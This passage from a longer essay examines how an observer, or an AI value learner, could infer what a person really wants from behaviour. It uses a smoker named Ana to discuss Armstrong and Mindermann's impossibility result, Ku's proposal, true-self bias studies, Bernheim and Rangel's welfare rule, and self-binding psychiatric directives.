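A wrong guess could do a lot of harm. Suppose we score each way Ana's year might go by how well it protects her health, on a scale of 0 to 10, and the friend's plan for helping her would score 7. The plan falls 3 points short of the best possible year if she wants health, and 7 points short if she wants the opposite. The two shortfalls always add up to 10, so one of them is at least 5, whatever the friend does. Armstrong and Mindermann give a general version, which they take from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues. If we assume nothing about the planner, then for any plan there is some goal by which its shortfall is at least half the largest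 possible shortfall.

### Asking her

Asking Ana what she wants doesn't settle which explanation is right. Speaking is something she does, so π already includes her saying "I want to stop smoking", along with everything else she would ever say on the subject. She says it because she wants to say it if she is a perfect planner, because she would rather not say it if she is a perverse one, and because she wants to stop and hopes for help if she is a weak-willed one. If the friend asks her which of these explanations is right, all three predict her answer equally well.

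Ana's words help only if the friend assumes that some of them are sincere, such as those she says when she is calm and has nothing to gain. This assumption is sensible and would rule out the first two explanations, but the friend couldn't confirm it by watching Ana for longer. To check it, the friend would have to compare what she says at those times with what she values, which is what the friend is trying to find out.

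When the friend used Bayes' theorem, the problem didn't show, because the friend had already assumed that contented smokers are less likely to say they want to stop. For two explanations that predict exactly the same behaviour, the evidence has the same probability under both and cancels out:

$$\frac{P(\text{weak-willed}\mid\text{evidence})}{P(\text{perfect}\mid\text{evidence})}=\frac{P(\text{weak-willed})}{P(\text{perfect})}$$

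However much the friend sees, the evidence will never favour one explanation over the other. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong compares this to a joke theory of physics in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity requires, so no observation could distinguish the two theories. An engineer would get the same answers from either theory, so the choice between them hardly matters, but the choice matters a great deal with preferences because people who agree on every prediction about Ana may still do opposite things to help her.

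A reader of Armstrong's post gave a less far-fetched example. Someone drinks coffee every morning and has never tried heroin. We could say that he doesn't really want the coffee and drinks it out of weakness. We could also say that he really wants heroin, since he would want more if he tried it, and that avoiding it is his mistake. Both accounts fit everything he does. Offering Ana the imaginary pill that would remove her craving leaves the same ambiguity. If she refused it, she might want to go on smoking, or she might want to stop but have a planner that is bad at taking pills.

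### Why the simplest explanation won't do

Scientists would normally reject the angels and the perverse planner as needlessly complicated. Surprisingly, Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work for goals. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Suppose the shortest program that predicts everything Ana does is a million characters long. We can turn any goal and planner that explain her behaviour into such a program by adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the goal, so no explanation can be much shorter than a million characters. But the explanation on which she plans perfectly is hardly any longer. It needs only the program for her behaviour, a line giving a score of 1 to whatever that program does, and a line choosing the highest score. The explanation on which she wants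 nothing is just as short. The right explanation can therefore be at most a few lines shorter than these two.

Suppose Ana wants to be healthy and is weak-willed. The reverse explanation, that she wants to ruin her health and has exactly the opposite failings, accounts for her behavior equally well. It is also about as simple as the true one, because reversing an explanation takes only two minus signs, one in front of the goal and one in front of the planner.

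These results assume a programming language in which such small changes take few characters. Somebody could invent a language that expresses the right explanation in one character and all the others in billions, but they would need to know the right explanation first. Armstrong and Mindermann considered counting a program's running time as well as its length, and found that the problem remains. Requiring the goal and the planner to be about equally complicated doesn't seem to help either, because we could then say that Ana plans perfectly on even dates and follows a list on odd ones.

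Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the explanation most of us would call reasonable is considerably more complicated than the silly ones. It has to include how far each choice a person makes is a mistake, and people's mistakes are intricate. In one experiment, people offered different amounts for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable explanation of their behaviour would have to include how much they would have paid if they hadn't thought about the digits. People also disagree, both between cultures and within them, about what counts as irrational, and they may change their minds when somebody argues with them. So a reasonable explanation contains information about whoever is judging, in addition to all the information in the behaviour.

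One referee for *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) objected in the conference's published reviews that an earlier draft had assumed, without justification, that the reasonable explanation is more complex than the others. The referee found the authors' reply convincing, and the final version labels the claim a conjecture. Even if the conjecture is false and the reasonable explanation is as short as the others, simplicity gives no reason to prefer it.

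### Looking inside Ana's head

The theorem is about behaviour, so one response is to look at what produces the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of how this could help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting as if he has that pair. Alice calls. She may be trusting the odds and trying to win the money, or trusting Bob's confidence and trying to seduce him by letting him win. If we could read the program in her head, we could see whether it estimates her chances from the cards and calls when her chances are good, or estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when her chances are bad.

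This works because the program's variables are named for what they represent, such as the probability of winning. Brain activity has no such labels, so if a scanner showed a surge when Ana saw a cigarette, we would still have to decide whether the surge was a desire, and so part of her goal, or a disturbance in her planner.

June Ku has proposed a way to assign the labels. In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku supposes that we have unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of a person's brain. We then look for the decision procedure that best fits the brain in three respects. It must mirror the brain's causal structure, it should compress the person's behaviour into a short description, and it should interpret the person charitably. To mirror the structure, we need a translation $f$ from brain states into states of the procedure, such that for every brain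 state $b$

$$f(\text{next state of the brain after }b)=\text{next state of the procedure after }f(b)$$

In other words, we get the same result whether we let the brain run and then translate, or translate first and then run the procedure. This improves on watching behaviour because, if Ana's brain compares options rather than looking her actions up in a list, we can reject the list as an explanation of her.

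But a translation can still reverse the sign of a person's values. One translation might treat a pattern in Ana's brain as a strong desire for health, and a later step as choosing what she most desires. Another could treat the same pattern as a strong aversion to health, and the later step as choosing what she most dislikes. Both match the same causes, and they are about equally short. To reject the second, we need Ku's requirement of charity, which is related to the principle that Davidson and Lewis used. Ku's later outline, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, explains that the procedure should have coherent probabilities and choose good means to its ends. These are plausible assumptions about people, but we didn't find them in the brain.

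Ku then proposes that Ana's values are those she would reach if she made better decisions by her own higher-order standards (for what to value and how to decide), without "unrelated distortions of value" along the way. They can therefore differ from what she wants now. An ideal computer would simulate many ways her thinking might develop and combine the results, giving more weight to those that satisfied her standards and kept her recognisably herself.

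A reader asked how to tell a distortion from a value, since "One person's bias may be another person's taste." Ku answered that a distortion is any change in someone's values that doesn't come from satisfying her own higher-order standards. So if Ana's standard is to trust what she thinks after a good night's sleep, her change of heart at eleven is a distortion. If her standard is to trust what she feels in the moment, it may not be. A considerable advantage of this proposal is that the answer depends on Ana rather than on whoever is interpreting her. However, it assumes that higher-order standards should take priority. Watson's objection to Frankfurt, that desires about desires are only more desires, applies here too.

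Ku wrote the proposal as code for an infinitely powerful computer, so nobody can run it. Ku reported that about 42 per cent of the procedures had automated tests. The proposal is best understood as a definition of what a person values, precise enough to make it easier to find where it makes assumptions.

### Making the assumptions explicit

Armstrong and Mindermann advise stating the assumptions. They call them normative assumptions because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. In *normative assumptions need not be complex*, Armstrong defines a normative assumption as anything that distinguishes between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well.

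Economists who infer preferences from choices often assume that people are fully rational. This immediately selects the perfect planner, so that anyone who fails at something she could have done must have wanted to fail. A gentler and very common assumption is that people make random errors but choose better options more often:

$$\frac{P(\text{smoke})}{P(\text{refrain})}=e^{V(\text{smoke})-V(\text{refrain})}$$

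If Ana smokes on four nights out of five, a ratio of 4 to 1, then under this assumption smoking is worth about 1.4 units more to her than refraining. The assumption handles occasional slips well. But Ana's lapses aren't random, since they happen at night when cigarettes are nearby, and each one would make an observer using this formula more confident that she wants to smoke.

Owain Evans and colleagues have built models that allow for particular biases, such as discounting the future too steeply, and estimate them along with the person's preferences. Given both of Ana's requests, such a model could conclude that she wants to stop. It would do so because its designers had classed steep discounting as a bias. Armstrong later sketched a broader method, summarised in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*. It starts from simple comparisons that people make in particular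 contexts, sorts them into levels, with preferences about other preferences higher up, and combines them from the top down. If Ana wishes she didn't crave cigarettes, that wish would help determine how much the craving counts. This again gives higher-order attitudes priority, and the method doesn't explain why they should have it.

We can still make ordinary judgements about people. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. They infer that we must share assumptions we didn't learn from observation alone. But these assumptions may still be wrong or self-serving, so it helps to know what they are.

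### The side that observers approve of

One such assumption seems to be that people are good underneath. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) asked participants about imaginary characters whose behaviour changed for better or worse, and found that participants were more likely to see a character's true self in behaviour they thought morally good. The true self means the deepest, most essential aspect of a person, as opposed to a surface self learned from others.

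Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of these studies with 803 Americans, compared with 130 and 201 participants in the originals. In their example about alcoholism, which resembles Ana's case, 65 per cent of participants attributed the character's change to the true self when it was for the better, but only 35 per cent did when it was for the worse. On average, participants attributed 2.7 of four good changes to the true self and 2.1 of four bad ones.

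The tendency isn't universal. A third of participants thought the change for the worse revealed the drinker's true self. For a romantic partner, the direction of the change made no clear difference. For a boss the pattern was reversed, with 44 per cent attributing the good change to the true self and 59 per cent the bad one, perhaps because people suspect that bosses are nice only when they have to be.

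The second study shows that observers use their own idea of what is good. Lee and Feldman described changes that conservatives tend to welcome, such as an atheist becoming religious, and changes that liberals tend to welcome, such as a global warming denier starting to support the environment. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how much each change came from the character's true self.

| | Changes liberals favour | Changes conservatives favour |
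|---|---|---|
| Liberal participants | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| Conservative participants | 5.6 | 6.6 |

Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, argue from five experiments that belief in a good true self also affects judgements that look purely psychological, about what somebody values and whether they have shown weakness of will. When Ana's friend calls her weak-willed, the friend may partly be saying that smoking is bad for her.

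The friend could check for this by changing the example. Suppose Ana says at noon, "I want to stop volunteering at the night shelter; don't let me sign up tonight," and at eleven asks her friend for the sign-up sheet. Many people would now be inclined to think the real Ana is the one who spoke at eleven, although the times, the words and the reversal are the same as before. If the friend's verdict changes too, the friend is relying on a view about smoking and shelters as well as evidence about Ana.

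That view isn't necessarily a mistake. Participants knew almost nothing about the characters, and it may be sensible to assume that a stranger's values are decent. People who interpret others charitably do roughly this on purpose. But the results weaken the argument from agreement. If nearly everyone who hears Ana's story concludes that she really wants to stop, the reason may be that nearly everyone disapproves of smoking.

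### A rule that takes no sides

The economists B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to judge what is better for a person without deciding what she really wants. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), they first separate the options a person has from the conditions in which she chooses, such as the time of day or the order in which a menu lists the dishes. Their rule is that $x$ is better for her than $y$, written $x\,P^*\,y$, if she never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available, whatever the conditions.

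Suppose Ana can have no cigarettes tonight, one cigarette or a whole packet. Her choices follow these rankings:

| When Ana chooses | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | None | One | Packet |
| Eleven | One | None | Packet |

She never takes the packet when she could have one cigarette or none, so both are better for her than the packet. But she chooses none over one at noon and one over none at eleven, so the rule ranks neither above the other. The friend should therefore not hand over a packet, but the rule doesn't settle whether to offer a single cigarette.

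Bernheim and Rangel proved that their rule never ranks options in a cycle. For example, if $a$ is better than $b$ and $b$ is better than $c$, then $c$ can't be better than $a$. The rule also never ranks another available option above one that the person would choose from those on offer, and no other rule with this property settles more cases. In an example like Ana's, where she could face the same options at both times and has a consistent ranking at each, one option is better than another only if noon Ana and eleven Ana both prefer it. The rule works like a committee in which every member has a veto, but using it doesn't require assuming that Ana is made up of separate agents.

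Even this cautious rule assumes that a cigarette is the same option whether Ana chooses it at eleven or at noon. If these were different options, her choices wouldn't conflict, but Bernheim and Rangel argue that they would then be useless as guidance. If "chosen by Ana at eleven" is part of what the cigarette is, her friend can't provide one by choosing on her behalf.

To get advice about a single cigarette, we would have to discount one of Ana's choices. Bernheim and Rangel note that some people would discount the later choice, because the reward is so close that it triggers lapses of self-control. Others would discount the earlier one, because people think about a pleasure too abstractly from a distance and appreciate it properly only when it is in front of them. We can't tell from her choices alone which one to discount, and asking Ana doesn't help. If she answers at noon, she is again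 deciding from a distance, and we don't yet know whether to trust decisions made that way. We could ask her which of her answers should count, but there would be no natural place to stop.

Bernheim and Rangel would, however, discount a choice if other evidence showed that the person had misunderstood her options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, and nobody concludes from this that they want to be hit by a car. Bernheim and Rangel argue that addiction can involve a similar error. On their reading of the neuroscience, repeated drug use disrupts the brain system that forecasts rewards, so that it forecasts wrongly when the user meets something associated with the drug. They would therefore rely on choices that addicts make away from such cues, including commitments made in advance.

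If this is true of Ana, it favours noon. It is also a better assumption than a general preference for calm reflection, because it is narrower and we can partly check it. Ana could write down at eleven how much she expects to enjoy the cigarette, and afterwards how much she enjoyed it. If she regularly expects far more than she gets, we have good reason to discount her choice at eleven. If her forecasts are accurate, her friend needs another reason to overrule her.

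### People who ask to be overruled

Even a friend who knew Ana's goal might not be entitled to impose it. Armstrong and Mindermann tried defining manipulation as putting someone in a situation where her behaviour serves her own goal badly. They noticed that, by this definition, failing to make a person perfectly rational also counts as manipulating her. They acknowledge that their mathematics doesn't yet include self-determination.

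Psychiatric patients and their doctors face this problem in practice. A self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, is a document in which someone consents in advance to compulsory treatment during a future crisis. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that, unlike with other advance directives, the person can't revoke it in the circumstances for which she wrote it. The Netherlands has had a law on these directives since 2008, but according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* very few people there have completed one.

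Much of the interest concerns bipolar disorder, in which people tend to recover well enough between episodes to plan for the next one. Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, describe people who know that mania will almost certainly do them enormous damage. Such a person may prefer that people they trust enforce treatment, even though the experience will be traumatic.

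Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, surveyed 932 people in contact with a British charity who said they had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. 77 per cent said it was a good idea for a person's advance plan to prevail even if she no longer agreed with it when ill, and 10 per cent said it was not. The researchers analysed the reasons that 565 respondents gave. Of those in favour, 89 per cent said that illness distorted their thinking. One, looking back on being detained, wrote, "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon."

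Those against argued almost the opposite. Forty per cent of them said that their thinking when unwell was still valid. One wrote, "I think how a person is feeling in a crisis is valid." Another enjoyed being manic, felt productive, and thought that the worst damage happened during depression, but didn't expect to convince a psychiatrist. About half had practical worries, such as changing their minds and forgetting to update the document.

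People who had experienced compulsory treatment were no more hostile to it than others. Of the 193 people who had been detained in hospital at least once, 85 per cent favoured self-binding directives. Gergel and colleagues also mention a small body of research in which a substantial proportion of patients, looking back, thought their involuntary treatment had been justified.

This is some evidence that patients later side with their earlier selves, but only about 6 per cent of the people on the charity's mailing list completed a questionnaire. The survey also asked about directives in general, not about what people thought after doctors had enforced one. Schelling's worry about Captain Ahab applies too, because people who approve before an episode and again after it are well both times, so their second opinion isn't independent of their first. Still, most of them remember being ill, so they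 have a better basis for judging than somebody who has never been ill.

The best argument for the earlier statement is that the person who made it foresaw the later one. Ana knew at noon that she would ask for a cigarette, and told her friend what to do about it. At eleven she asked for one without explaining why her request at noon no longer mattered. A person who can't bind herself also has less control over her life, since she may abandon any plan in her worst hour. And some mistakes are permanent. One respondent said they often came out of an episode extraordinarily grateful not to have died by suicide.

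On the other hand, the later speaker knows what the situation is like, which the earlier one had to imagine. She is also the one who has to live through whatever others do to her. If people could never override their own instructions, they couldn't learn anything their earlier selves hadn't anticipated, and Huckleberry Finn could have bound himself to hand over Jim. If a friend treats every change of mind as a symptom, Ana has no way to show that she has really changed hers.

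Most of the respondents with bipolar disorder seemed to resolve this by asking whether the person could still make decisions. They assumed that a directive would take effect only once illness had clearly taken that ability away. Their reasoning therefore supports the earlier statement in severe mania but doesn't apply to Ana, who is sober and understands what she is asking for. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* notes that some people have also proposed such contracts for addiction, and says that the person would most likely still be legally competent when others enforced the contract.

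Ana's friend has an easier decision than a psychiatrist enforcing a directive, though, because the friend doesn't need the authority to detain anybody or control her body. Keeping the packet in a pocket is only declining to help, and Ana can still walk to a shop. So the friend can act with much less certainty about what she values. The friend could also ask her at noon what would count as a real change of mind, such as still wanting a cigarette after breakfast the next day. Ana might reject that test at eleven, but the friend would at least be using an assumption Ana had chosen herself.
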